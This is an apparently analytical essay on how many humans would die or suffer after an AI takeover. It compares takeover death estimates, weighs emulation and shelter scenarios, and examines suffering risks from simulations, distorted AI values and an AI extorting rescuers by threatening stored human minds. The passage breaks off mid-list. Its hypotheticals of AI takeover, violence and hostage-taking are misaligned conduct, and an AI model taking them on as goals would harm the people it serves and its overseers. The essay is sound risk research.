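A commenter objected that Greenblatt was wrong to infer from "slight caring" that an AI would spend a small share of its resources on people. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. By the earlier estimate, the AI would lose 0.3 galaxies, or about 30 billion stars, by sheltering everyone for a month, so even an AI that slightly preferred a universe with people in it might choose the stars instead.

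Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a small share of whatever one has. People often have preferences like this. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter wouldn't keep people alive out of kindness. The commenter thought that Greenblatt's kind of caring suited humans but was a bad fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Nobody has evidence about which kind of caring a superintelligence would have, which is a serious weakness in the 85% estimate. This weakness affects the case for kindness much more than the case for trade, since a buyer could offer the AI more than 0.3 galaxies.

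Other readers chose much lower inputs. The reader who gave trade with aliens a 5–10% chance of saving people gave only 1% each to preferences left over from training and to acausal trade with humans in other branches of history. This reader capped the overall chance at 10–15%, which is why the table includes a row for 15%. Another commenter thought kindness should get at most about 25% and trade at most 50%, and personally put both far lower.

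### How violent a takeover would be

Greenblatt's 25% estimate for deaths in the struggle for power is based partly on a comparison with human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Two commenters replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, or at least want to avoid sanctions, whereas an AI with robots doesn't need subjects or customers. That seems right, but Greenblatt also argues that an AI gaining power steadily may not want to provoke a response, and that by the time it can safely kill everyone, it may gain almost nothing by doing so. He thinks this was true of the AIs in the scenario *AI 2027*.

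A weaker AI would have more reason to kill. One commenter suggested that it could start a nuclear war, since people are more vulnerable than machines to nuclear weapons. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the commenter accepted that their higher figure was probably out of date. However, Greenblatt thinks mass deaths become more likely with many rogue AIs in different situations, because only one of them has to benefit from a pandemic.

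### Other estimates that assume a takeover

Paul Christiano arrived at a similar figure earlier. In his comment on Nate Soares's post, he wrote that the chance of a takeover causing billions of deaths was more like 50% than 99%. His guesses published in 2023 put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%, which again implies a 50% chance of most humans dying if a takeover happens. He said the chance that most people die was fairly close to the share of people he expected to die. He warned that his numbers should be treated as having half a significant figure, since he might say 50% one day and 66% the next.

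Yudkowsky and Soares give no number, but they write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They say their book's title doesn't express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend.

In 2026, another writer on LessWrong answered Greenblatt, estimating that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. This writer expects a takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and the AI would then lose or exterminate them. The writer also compares takeovers with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The argument about resistance applies best to the struggle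 for power, because people could no longer resist much once AIs held effectively all power, as Greenblatt's definition of takeover requires.

The 89% also depends on what counts as a takeover. The writer's figures for all futures, with or without a takeover, are:

- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny fraction of humanity surviving in something like a zoo
- an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people
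- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%

If the middle group loses half its people on average, total expected deaths are 33%. Dividing that by the 37% chance of the first two outcomes gives 89%, so the writer seems to have left out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 10 of the remaining 63 percentage points, the result would be 33 divided by 47, or 70%.

### Forecasts that don't assume a takeover

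The probabilities of extinction in the news usually take into account the chance that no takeover happens. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Alignment Science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. These figures aren't directly comparable to Greenblatt's 25%, which is the chance of extinction if a takeover happens and must first be multiplied by the chance of a takeover. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris, commenting on a survey of AI safety leaders, put that chance at 35% over ten years and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Together, their figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction, though Greenblatt thinks extinction could take much longer than ten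 years.

Christiano published new estimates when he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that "most people could die" if control is lost, but gave no new probability for that. He described the numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

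Polls often combine death with loss of power. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk. In February 2026, they gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but thought disempowerment had a significant chance. We therefore can't use the median to estimate how many people would survive a takeover, because the question treats a permanent takeover that kills nobody the same as extinction. People who attend such a meeting are also likely to be unusually worried about AI.

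A small online poll from December 2025, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, asked separately about mass loss of life and disempowerment without mass loss of life. The median estimate for each was 15% if someone builds AI with general human-level abilities. That would fit Christiano's ratio of one half, but only 12 people answered the first question and no more than seven the second. About 80% of the 21 people who answered another question didn't count disempowerment as "doom".

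Larger panels have estimated the chance of mass deaths from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median estimate for the period to 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. These figures include disasters caused by people using AI as well as AI takeovers.

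The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), on the public forecasting site Metaculus, addresses survival more directly. It includes a question from the user Tamay about whether an AI catastrophe, if one happens, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. The combined forecast was 68% when 226 people had answered, but 30% by November 2025, when 309 had. Because the forecast has changed so much, it isn't much of a check on Greenblatt's numbers.

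### What counts as death

The estimates also differ in what they count. Greenblatt's definition of death covers some people whose minds still exist, and leaves out some minds that might exist later:

| What happens | How Greenblatt counts it |
|---|---|
| A person lives on in a shelter, even in poor conditions | Survival |
| The AI emulates a person who accepts this on reflection | Survival |
| The AI emulates a person who would reject this on reflection | Death |
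| The AI stores a person's mind and never runs it | Death |
| The AI rewires a person's brain into someone very different, without consent | Death |
| The AI later simulates humans who don't derive from people now alive | Not counted |

Soares counts people as dead even if aliens later restore them, whereas Greenblatt could count them as survivors if they were content with the result. Part of the gap between the estimates of 25% and "overwhelmingly" likely may therefore come from different definitions of death and survival. One commenter described a harder case, where the AI lets people choose between death, a bare shelter and a far more comfortable life as an emulation. Most might choose emulation, but it's unclear whether that would be real consent.

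The estimates also cover different periods. Greenblatt counts extinction if the takeover causes it within 300 years, while Christiano's 2023 figures cover the first ten years after people build powerful AI. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a fairly kind AI under which most biological humans die, die out or become emulations with doubtful consent 10 to 80 years later. Christiano's period would exclude most of those deaths. The risk of extinction is also a different measure from expected deaths. If an AI kept 1,000 people on a space station and killed everyone else, humanity would not be extinct, even though 99.99999% of people would have died.

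Greenblatt's figures don't show how many of the dead would still exist in some form. He expects about half of all people to die by his definition, so the share who die but remain as stored records or unwanted emulations could be anywhere from zero to about half of humanity. He says counting unwanted emulations as survivors wouldn't change his numbers much, which suggests he expects few of them. He also thinks an AI that had made emulations would run them if it had any motive to, because running some would take so few resources. He gives no estimate for stored records.

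The number of people alive at the takeover doesn't limit how many simulated humans an AI could create later. The reader who gave leftover preferences only a 1% chance guessed that if an AI took over with some goal involving humans, there was a 99% chance it would create crude simulated people who praised its work all day. The reader said the 99% was made up. Greenblatt could count that outcome as extinction, even if the simulated people outnumbered everyone who had ever lived.

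None of these estimates includes probabilities for how well the survivors would live. Someone responding to Christiano's list came closest, imagining that many humans would have "pretty reasonable lives" in about half of takeovers, but didn't explain why. Greenblatt notes that living people could face something as bad as death or worse, but doesn't say how likely that is.

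## What neglect would be like for the minds that are kept

A keeper *neglects* a mind if it neither tries to help it nor tries to harm it, and spends no more on it than the keeper's own purpose requires. A landlord who only wants a building to stay standing will mend the roof and ignore the broken heating. An AI that needed people alive would likewise give them air and food, but it would have no reason to treat a bad back that was never going to kill anyone. (An AI that experimented on people, ran models of them in huge numbers, cared for them in a distorted way or used them for threats would be doing more than neglecting them.)

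### Records that nobody runs

A stored record has no experiences, so it can't be lonely or in pain. It is less clear whether the person it came from loses anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026) defines dying as losing the capacity to sustain oneself as living things do. A frozen embryo still has that capacity, so a clinic that thaws it revives something that was alive all along. The entry contrasts this with an imaginary machine that takes a person apart, stores the atoms and later reassembles them exactly. The person wouldn't be alive while the atoms were in storage, and the machine would at best bring them back from the dead. A brain scan is much more like the stored atoms than like the embryo. By this definition, everyone in an AI's archive is dead, even if the AI runs some of them later.

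Epicurus argued that death can't harm the person who dies, since there is nobody left to feel the harm. Deprivationists reply that it harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. On their view, leaving people in storage harms them if the AI would otherwise have run them in a pleasant world, but spares them if it would have run them in misery.

The answer also depends on what a person is. Some philosophers think people are animals, in which case running a scan makes somebody new and the file preserves no one. Others think a person lasts as long as their psychology does. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person can survive as an emulation, much as if they had woken from a coma. If they are right, someone in an unused file is like a coma patient whom nobody plans to wake, and the loss stays reversible until the AI deletes the file.

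Scott Aaronson gives a different reason to object to deletion in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He suggests that deleting a copy of an emulated person that has a backup is at worst like damaging property, but that deleting the last copy should count as murder because it deprives the rest of society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. This reason is much weaker after a takeover, when the rest of society may be in the same archive and unable to notice the loss.

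### People in a shelter

In the kind of shelter Greenblatt imagines in the Redwood Research notes, people's living conditions would depend on why the AI wanted them. If it only wanted living bodies, bunks and plain food would be enough. If it wanted to watch children grow up normally, it would have to build something closer to a town.

The AI might also keep the minds apart. Yudkowsky and Soares's online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* include the example of an AI that separates people so that they can't kill one another. Research on solitary confinement is the closest human evidence of what that would be like.

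*Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of prisoners who spent 22 to 24 hours a day alone in a cell. It combined five of them, covering 4,517 people, to compare psychological symptoms. Prisoners who had been in solitary scored 0.45 standard deviations worse than prisoners in ordinary housing. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner was doing worse than about 67% of those in ordinary housing. The gap was 0.41 standard deviations for depression and anxiety, 0.38 for hostility and 0.35 for psychotic symptoms. In the largest study, prisoners who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely to die by suicide in the year after their release.

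*Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) covers only solitary confinement used as a punishment. One study in the review followed more than 134,000 people in New York City's jails and found that the odds of self-harm were about ten times as high for those who had been in punitive isolation. Another found that each further 90-day stay raised the odds by about 3%.

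Prisoners with a mental disorder are somewhat more likely to be put in solitary, which could explain some of the gap Luigi and colleagues found. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the gap grew to 0.51 when they removed a study made up entirely of mentally ill prisoners. A bigger problem here is that most of the studies didn't record how long people were isolated, and the two that tracked depression over time lasted at most about three months. In one, the isolated prisoners improved over two months. In the other, they stayed depressed while prisoners who weren't isolated got better. We can't infer much from either result about decades or centuries of isolation.

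Prison is an imperfect comparison in other ways too. Most prisoners expect to get out, and someone brings their meals, whereas a person isolated by an AI might not expect to be released or to see another human again. On the other hand, Luigi and colleagues note that hostile staff may trouble prisoners as much as the isolation does, and an indifferent AI would not be hostile. It seems safe to conclude that long isolation would harm many people, but not to estimate how much.

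A neglectful AI probably wouldn't isolate people in a shelter unless its purpose required it. Solitary confinement costs more than twice as much as ordinary prison housing, and an AI would likewise need fewer materials for one large room than for thousands of sealed cells. People would more likely be in danger from each other. The AI might post guards to stop anyone from building a rival to it, but those guards would have no reason to break up a fight.

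Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, counts you as vulnerable to someone if you need something in order to flourish, can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. You become less vulnerable as the number of independent suppliers grows. If the AI delivers all of a shelter's food through one hatch, whoever controls the hatch controls everyone in the shelter. Delivering food to every room would prevent this with only slightly more effort, but an AI that just wants most of the people to stay alive has no reason to do it.

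People might solve the problem themselves by forming a government and sharing the food. They would at least have some advantages people have always had against tyrants, who need sleep and helpers and eventually die.

### Emulations left to themselves

An emulated tyrant might have none of these weaknesses. In one example, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that won't spare much matter for humans, so it digitises everyone's brains, puts them in a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first people to master the environment become permanent dictators of a clump of computers that floats in space until the stars die out.

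Someone who mastered the environment would have much more power than any human ruler has had. Anders Sandberg has written that anybody with access to the system running an emulation can erase or change its mental states. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza say that whoever runs such a world has "godlike powers" over the minds in it. That person could adjust people's personalities, bring back the dead, or return the whole world to an earlier saved state. A dictator with those powers could undo a rebellion or edit the rebels so that they no longer wanted to rebel.

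The longer a simulation runs, the more likely it is that somebody takes permanent control. Suppose the chance is one in 1,000 per century of simulated life. The chance that it has happened is then 63% after 100,000 years and more than 99% after 500,000, and fast computers could run that much simulated history within a few decades. Bostrom and Shulman make a related point about digital societies in general. If wars and revolutions came at the same intervals as in human history, but measured in digital time, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to live out a normal lifespan. They conclude that people would need an extremely stable peace.

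A good regime could also become permanent. The first person to master the environment might lock the controls so that nobody could ever edit or delete anyone else. The outcome would then depend on who got there first. The AI could also lock the controls before it left, which would take very little work, or build a world whose inhabitants couldn't reach them. It might do so to keep its copies accurate, since a dictator who rewrote people's minds would spoil them as evidence. But it wouldn't need to protect the running copies if it had untouched originals in storage.

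Chomanski would instead have emulations earn money and pay for security. Several companies or governments would compete for their custom, so an emulation could switch if its protectors mistreated it. Chomanski favours this arrangement because it doesn't rely on anyone's goodwill, but a takeover by a single AI might leave emulations with no choice of protector. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something like child protection services for digital minds, because someone could imprison or mistreat them inside a computer without anybody outside noticing. A neglectful keeper wouldn't set up such a service or check for mistreatment itself.

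An emulation might have no simulated surroundings at all, since running a brain without them takes the least computation. This would deprive it of far more than a prison cell does. An AI that wanted to know how people normally behave would have to provide a reasonably convincing environment, because a mind without sight, sound or company would soon stop behaving normally. An AI that only wanted the emulations to be running, perhaps because someone was paying it for each one, would have no reason to provide one unless the buyer checked.

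### Faults and repeated runs

Emulations could also go wrong, and an AI would repair only the faults that interfered with its purpose. According to BioEdge, Sandberg worries that a damaged human emulation might be mentally ill with no prospect of a cure. If people felt bound to treat it as they would a human patient, they couldn't switch it off, and such patients might accumulate. An indifferent AI would feel no such obligation and would probably delete a useless run, which would end the suffering sooner. A fault that hurt the emulation without affecting its results would be worse, because the AI would have no reason to fix it. For example, an emulation might have a constant headache and still answer questions correctly. Sandberg also told Gizmodo that an emulation might be unable to express its wishes, so it might not be able to report the headache even to a keeper who would help.

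Some faults might make neglect easier to bear. An emulation that couldn't form new memories wouldn't remember yesterday's boredom, so a thousand years in the same room would distress it less than they would a healthy mind. But if it was frightened when it woke, it might stay frightened, because it could never learn that nothing was going to happen.

Something similar applies to the occasional runs in a controlled setting that Yudkowsky and Soares allow for. The person wouldn't experience the gaps between runs, even if they lasted a million years. Their experience would depend on the total length of the runs and where each one started. If the AI saved the person's state at the end of every run and resumed from there, they could get used to their situation. If it always started from the original scan, they would wake each time with their last memories of Earth, perhaps from the middle of the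 takeover. A thousand one-hour runs would then contain a thousand equally bewildering first hours. Bostrom and Shulman think two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, so on their view the later hours would count as much as the first. A minute of explanation at the start might help a great deal, but the AI would provide it only if calm people gave better answers.

### Whether a mind could stop

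Any of these lives would be less frightening if the person could end it. The same issue arises in cryonics, the practice of freezing people after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed it, wrote in 1964 that customers had nothing to lose, since anyone who disliked the future could die then or go back into the freezer. Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, replies that they might wake in a *trap situation*, where their lives have permanently stopped being worth living and they cannot end them.

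In one of Story's examples, a company uploads someone to a virtual world that runs at 10,000 times normal speed, and won't let its profitable residents leave. If the company keeps the world running for 50 years, the person lives through 500,000 years of unbearable tedium. Owners who aren't greedy might also trap an unusual resident, by forbidding suicide for reasons that are good for most of the others. Story doesn't estimate how likely such traps are, and argues only that anyone who calls cryonics a risk-free bet has overlooked them. Story also notes that a very unhappy person might be unwilling to end their life even if they could, so waking could be worse than never waking even for someone who isn't trapped.

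An indifferent AI could trap emulated people without intending to, because they can die only if their world is programmed to allow it. A simplified body that never ages and can't be injured takes less computation than a realistic one, so an AI that used simplified bodies to save computing power would also make people immortal.

It would not usually run them for long without some continuing purpose, however. Emulations use power, so an AI that put no weight on people and had no further use for them would switch them off. Very long neglect is therefore most likely when merely keeping the minds running, or keeping them alive, satisfies the AI's purpose. Whether it would let anyone leave depends on that purpose:

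| Why the AI keeps the mind | Would it let a body or a running copy die? | Would it let someone delete the last record? |
|---|---|---|
| It has no remaining purpose | Yes | Yes, but it may not provide a way |
| It wants data | Yes, once it has a good scan or enough other subjects | Not while it has questions left |
| It hopes to sell the mind | Yes, if it can sell a copy | No |
| It wants existing people to go on living | No | No |
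| It wants existing people to get what they want | Yes, if they want to die | Yes, if they want that too |

The last two rows both describe an AI that cares slightly about people. They would be hard to tell apart before a takeover, because nearly everyone wants to live. But if someone stopped wanting to live, only the AI in the second of these rows would let them die.

An AI with a good backup could let individual minds die, but those deaths may not be final. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that emulations could have "partial deaths", in which someone restores a destroyed emulation from an earlier backup and it loses only its memories since then. He thought these deaths seemed less bad than ordinary ones. That is reassuring for an emulation that wants to go on living, but a partial death is not enough for one that wants never to experience anything again, because the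 AI could restart the same person from a point before they decided this. The new copy wouldn't remember the decision, and might have to live through the same years to reach it again. A dictator could do this too, even if the AI had no objection to anyone's death.

A strictly indifferent AI that hoped to sell human minds would have reason to refuse even a few requests for deletion. Granting them would lose it almost nothing, especially if it had billions of other people on file, but it would put no weight on the requests, so even a tiny chance of a sale would be enough to refuse. Refusing would also take no effort, because the AI could stop an emulation from deleting its own records by never giving it access to them, whereas it would have to watch people in a shelter constantly to stop them from dying.

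## How suffering could arise without any wish to cause it

An AI indifferent to people could harm them more by pursuing a goal that involved their distress than by neglecting them. The worst such outcomes are called *s-risks*. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk as the risk of an outcome with far more severe suffering than all that has occurred on Earth so far.

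They describe several ways in which a future could be this bad. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, only a small fraction of minds may suffer terribly, but there are so many minds that their suffering outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. In a *net suffering outcome*, more people lead mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a *pan-generational* net suffering outcome, the same is true of all the people who will ever live. If a takeover left only 10,000 people, all captives, 6,000 miserable ones would be enough for a net suffering outcome, but 10,000 people are far too few for an s-risk.

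### The case that indifference means little suffering

An AI that wants titanium cubes gains nothing from anyone's pain, and it would switch off people who served no purpose rather than torment them. If it needed to predict people, the most efficient model might leave out feelings.

Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". People keep farm animals in bad conditions because that is the easiest way to get meat, and they might stop if growing meat from cells became easier. Machines have likewise reduced the demand for slaves. A superintelligence should be very good at finding such substitutes, though West accepts that efficiency could also lead to suffering.

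Consciousness might be inefficient. Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes Schneider's argument that people need conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks, so a superintelligence that had mastered everything might do without it. Tomasik is sympathetic to the general idea. Once an AI had built its factories, most of its work might be mechanical, with few of the accidents and conflicts that make animals suffer.

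On the other side, Sotala and Gloor point out that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI might therefore give its robots and internal programs something like pain, and would have no empathy to stop it. Writers on s-risks call such programs *suffering subroutines*. There could be vast numbers of them, but they probably wouldn't be human, since an AI that could design its own workers would have little use for human ones. So the case for little suffering seems right for human minds, unless their distress serves a purpose or accompanies something that does.

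After a takeover by an indifferent AI, one general reason to expect more happiness than suffering would no longer hold. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that some civilisations might devote resources to producing as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible from each unit of energy. Even a slight preference for pleasure could then make happiness outweigh suffering. Sotala and Gloor note that this might not happen if a single uncompassionate power prevented anyone from producing the happiness. An indifferent AI in full control would have much the same effect, because it wouldn't produce happiness itself and nobody else could.

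In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Bradford Saad gives rough probabilities for simulations of at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. If nothing halts technological progress this century, Saad sees a 60% chance that such simulations could contain conscious minds. If they could, Saad sees a 75% chance that someone runs them in large numbers, for a combined chance of 45%. Most of the remaining 25% is a 15% chance that people lose control to AIs that choose not to run them. Saad doesn't estimate how likely conscious simulations are after a takeover.

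### Experiments that need real distress

An anaesthetic lets a vet operate on a dog without hurting it, but it's no use to someone studying how frightened dogs behave. An AI would have the same problem if it wanted to know how a species bargains when it believes it is about to be destroyed. Its simulation would be accurate only if the simulated minds believed the threat, and believing it might terrify them.

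Tomasik expects experiments "without the digital equivalent of anaesthesia" to be one of the main sources of suffering under an uncontrolled AI. The argument relies on Stephen Wolfram's principle of *computational irreducibility*, which says that there is no quicker way to predict some systems than to work through every step. If brains and ecosystems are like this, an AI would have to simulate them in great detail and in large numbers.

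Saad thinks even a superintelligence might need simulations. Its computing power would be limited, so it would have to approximate a society's future rather than calculate it exactly from the laws of physics, and simulations are often good approximations. Anyone who uses them to estimate how often something happens will presumably run many.

This would cause much suffering only if the AI had questions about minds in distress, the answers were worth the computation, and no model without feelings could be equally accurate. I think the last condition is the hardest to meet.

 

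Saad suggests running experiments on simulated people or animals that aren't conscious, or that have only pleasant experiences. In one case Saad cites, computer simulations predicted drug damage to the human heart better than animal tests did. Fear is harder to study this way because the feeling is part of what the experimenter is studying. But a bank can estimate how many customers will withdraw their savings in a panic without creating a simulation that feels fear.

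An indifferent AI would use a model that feels nothing in place of a simulated mind only if the model worked at least as efficiently, whereas a humane researcher would accept a slightly worse answer to avoid hurting anyone. Such models would probably reduce the number of distressing experiments, though some could still happen. The AI could also save its results, so it wouldn't need to repeat an experiment. The number of distressing experiments would become very large only if the AI had many questions about minds under stress, perhaps because it expected to bargain or fight with many other species.

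### Re-running history

An accurate simulation of fourteenth-century Europe has to include the Black Death. The AI might have no interest in the suffering, but removing it would make the simulation less accurate, because people who neither feared the plague nor mourned its victims would have behaved differently.

Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might simulate the evolution of life to estimate whether it will meet other civilisations. The simulations would help it locate the "Great Filter", Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops most lifeless matter from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes an AI simulating evolution on planets with different starting conditions for the same purpose. This could recreate millions of years of human and animal suffering many times in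 parallel. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, also lists detailed simulations of evolution among the ways a civilisation could cause suffering by accident.

The number of runs depends on how precise an answer the AI wants. For example, a thousand runs would show how often a history ends in an AI takeover to within about three percentage points, and a million would show it to within a tenth of a point. Each tenfold improvement in precision takes a hundred times as many runs. An AI making plans for billions of galaxies might find the extra precision worth many more runs.

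Tomasik doubts that anyone could simulate a planet exactly on a computer smaller than the planet. If he is right, even an AI with billions of planets could simulate only billions of worlds exactly, so it would have to simplify. It might model most of a planet coarsely and save the detail for living things. If the fate of a civilisation depends mainly on climate, geography and resources, the AI might not need to simulate individual minds at all. Ecologists get useful results from very coarse models, and an AI could study the origin of life with real chemicals in a laboratory.

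This objection is strong against simulating all of history in detail, but weaker against modelling individual minds only for the months that mattered. Many of those months would probably fall in wars, famines and other crises, when individual decisions can change a great deal. A simplified history could therefore contain far fewer minds than the original, but those minds could spend a larger share of their time in distress.

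### Care that fixes on the wrong feature

An AI with a slight concern for people might value something about them that doesn't depend on their happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 article describes AIs that want minds to exist but don't care what they experience, or that misjudge how happy they are. Saad adds that an AI could mistake bad experiences for good ones or put the neutral point in the wrong place. For example, an AI might want everyone to be above zero on a scale from −10 to +10. If its zero is where people would put −4, it will be satisfied with lives that people find miserable.

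Saving computing power could have a similar effect. Tomasik imagines an AI that sets out to create huge numbers of simulated human lives but leaves out some of the detail. The imperfect humans might develop mental disorders, or go mad because their surroundings are so strange.

An AI could also learn a real human value and give it too much weight. Sotala and Gloor mention people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they thought the drugs might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from historical records might decide that preserving propriety matters more than preventing pain.

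A simple programming error can reverse an AI's goal. Saad recounts how OpenAI accidentally flipped a sign while training GPT-2, an early language model, so that it learned to express negative sentiment while the developers slept. A superintelligence with a reversed version of human values would pursue what people most hate. It would no longer be indifferent, though nobody would have intended this. Sotala and Gloor report Yudkowsky's proposal to avoid giving an AI a complete representation of human values, so that no small change could make it pursue the opposite.

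Tomasik thinks the risk of accidentally creating suffering humans is close to zero for an AI with completely random goals. He thinks the risk is also fairly low for an AI that people still control, because they could notice the problem and fix it. It may be highest if an AI's goals are close to human values but people can no longer correct it.

Such near misses might be rare. The reader of the Redwood Research notes who gave leftover preferences only a 1% chance of saving people argued that alignment would have to go very well for an AI to care about humans for their own sake, and that if it went that well there would be no takeover. But alignment wouldn't have to go that well for an AI to care about humans in a distorted way. A better reason to think near misses are rare is that people so obviously don't want to suffer that an AI that had learned anything about what they want would probably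 have learned this. That would protect people from an AI that cared about their wishes, but not from one that only wanted them to exist, look cheerful or praise its work. Greenblatt thinks such distorted goals could make the universe somewhat worse than an empty one, though probably much less bad than if an AI were trying to maximise suffering.

### Minds held as hostages

An AI that hoped to sell human minds to a rescuer could also threaten to hurt them. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that creates suffering minds to extort concessions from an opponent who cares about suffering. For the threat to work, the opponent has to care about the minds, have something the AI wants and be able to learn of the threat. The AI wouldn't need living captives, because it could threaten to run a stored record of a mind in terrible conditions.

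If the rescuer refuses the AI's demand, the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat and uses up some power. A rescuer who expects the AI to reconsider can safely ignore the threat, so the AI has to commit in advance to carrying it out. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) suggests that AIs might do this by creating subagents that must follow instructions others can inspect.

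Such commitments can go wrong even when both sides want a deal. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource before either can see what the other has done. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. If one successor had also committed to harming hostages when its demand failed, it would now harm them.

You might expect refusal to put an end to extortion, since there is no point in threatening someone who never pays. But refusal has to be very reliable if threats use few resources. Let *q* be the chance that the target pays, *D* the amount demanded, and *k* what the AI loses by carrying out the threat. Making the threat is worthwhile when

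*qD* > (1 − *q*)*k*.

If the AI demands a galaxy and would lose one star's worth of resources, *q* only has to exceed one in 100 billion. But the threat might provoke a war. In that case, *k* could be far larger, and the AI might do better to sell the minds honestly.

DiGiovanni's agenda studies ways to make failed bargaining less harmful without changing who gets what. These are *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. One example is a *surrogate goal*. The rescuer could build a successor that objected to something harmless, such as making blue spheres, slightly more than to human suffering. An extortionist would then threaten to make blue spheres, and if the bargaining failed, nobody would be hurt. This works only if the successor concedes as much as the rescuer would have. Otherwise, the extortionist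 may prefer its original threat.

Another possibility is for the parties to simulate a war and abide by the result instead of fighting a real one. (The simulation would have to leave out soldiers who can feel.)

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to adopt such arrangements by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. Each party might fear that the others would demand more once failure became less harmful, or they might insist on different arrangements. Developers could also rule out such arrangements by accident. For example, if they forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. Sotala and Gloor warn that if developers gave an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering, other superintelligences might create suffering to coerce it.

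The Center on Long-Term Risk's recent work has focused mainly on conflict. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes tests for traits that would make AIs more likely to create suffering deliberately during a conflict. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) extends this to AIs with other motives for creating suffering.

The newer agenda matters here because training might not leave an AI indifferent. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. Some of the models then said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases. The Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions unpublished experiments on whether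 zero-sum games can teach a model spite. A spiteful AI would be a more convincing extortionist than an indifferent one because it would have its own reason to carry out its threats.

### Would a human-guided AI cause less suffering?

Tomasik compares an uncontrolled AI with one guided by human values, using invented scores in arbitrary units. The table groups two small items about nature and adds totals.

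| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | Human-guided AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | not scored |
| Wild animals and simulations of nature | not scored | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | not scored | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | not scored | −15 |
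| Unknown physics that allows a larger universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | not scored | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

The totals are almost equal, but Tomasik stresses that the uncertainty is huge. The near tie also depends on the two most speculative rows, unknown physics and unforeseen ways to reduce suffering. Without them, the uncontrolled AI scores −110 and the human-guided one −208. Some uncontrolled AIs might instead want to minimise something, and so prefer a smaller universe. Tomasik would then change the −100 for physics to about +50, which would bring that AI's total to −60.

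The human-guided AI scores badly mainly because people would want far more conscious simulations. Most of these might be pleasant, but some could be violent games with monsters that feel pain. The scores count only suffering, not the happiness a human-guided future could contain, and they cover every kind of mind. The most relevant item for humans kept by an uncontrolled AI is experiments, where Tomasik expects human empathy to reduce the suffering by only a quarter.

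### Counting the time spent in distress

A rough way to compare the forms of preservation is to multiply the number of minds by how long each one runs and by the share of that time it spends in distress. The result is a number of *mind-years in distress*. All the inputs below are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- *Archive:* the AI stores everyone, but wakes only a million people, for an hour each. They are distressed half the time.
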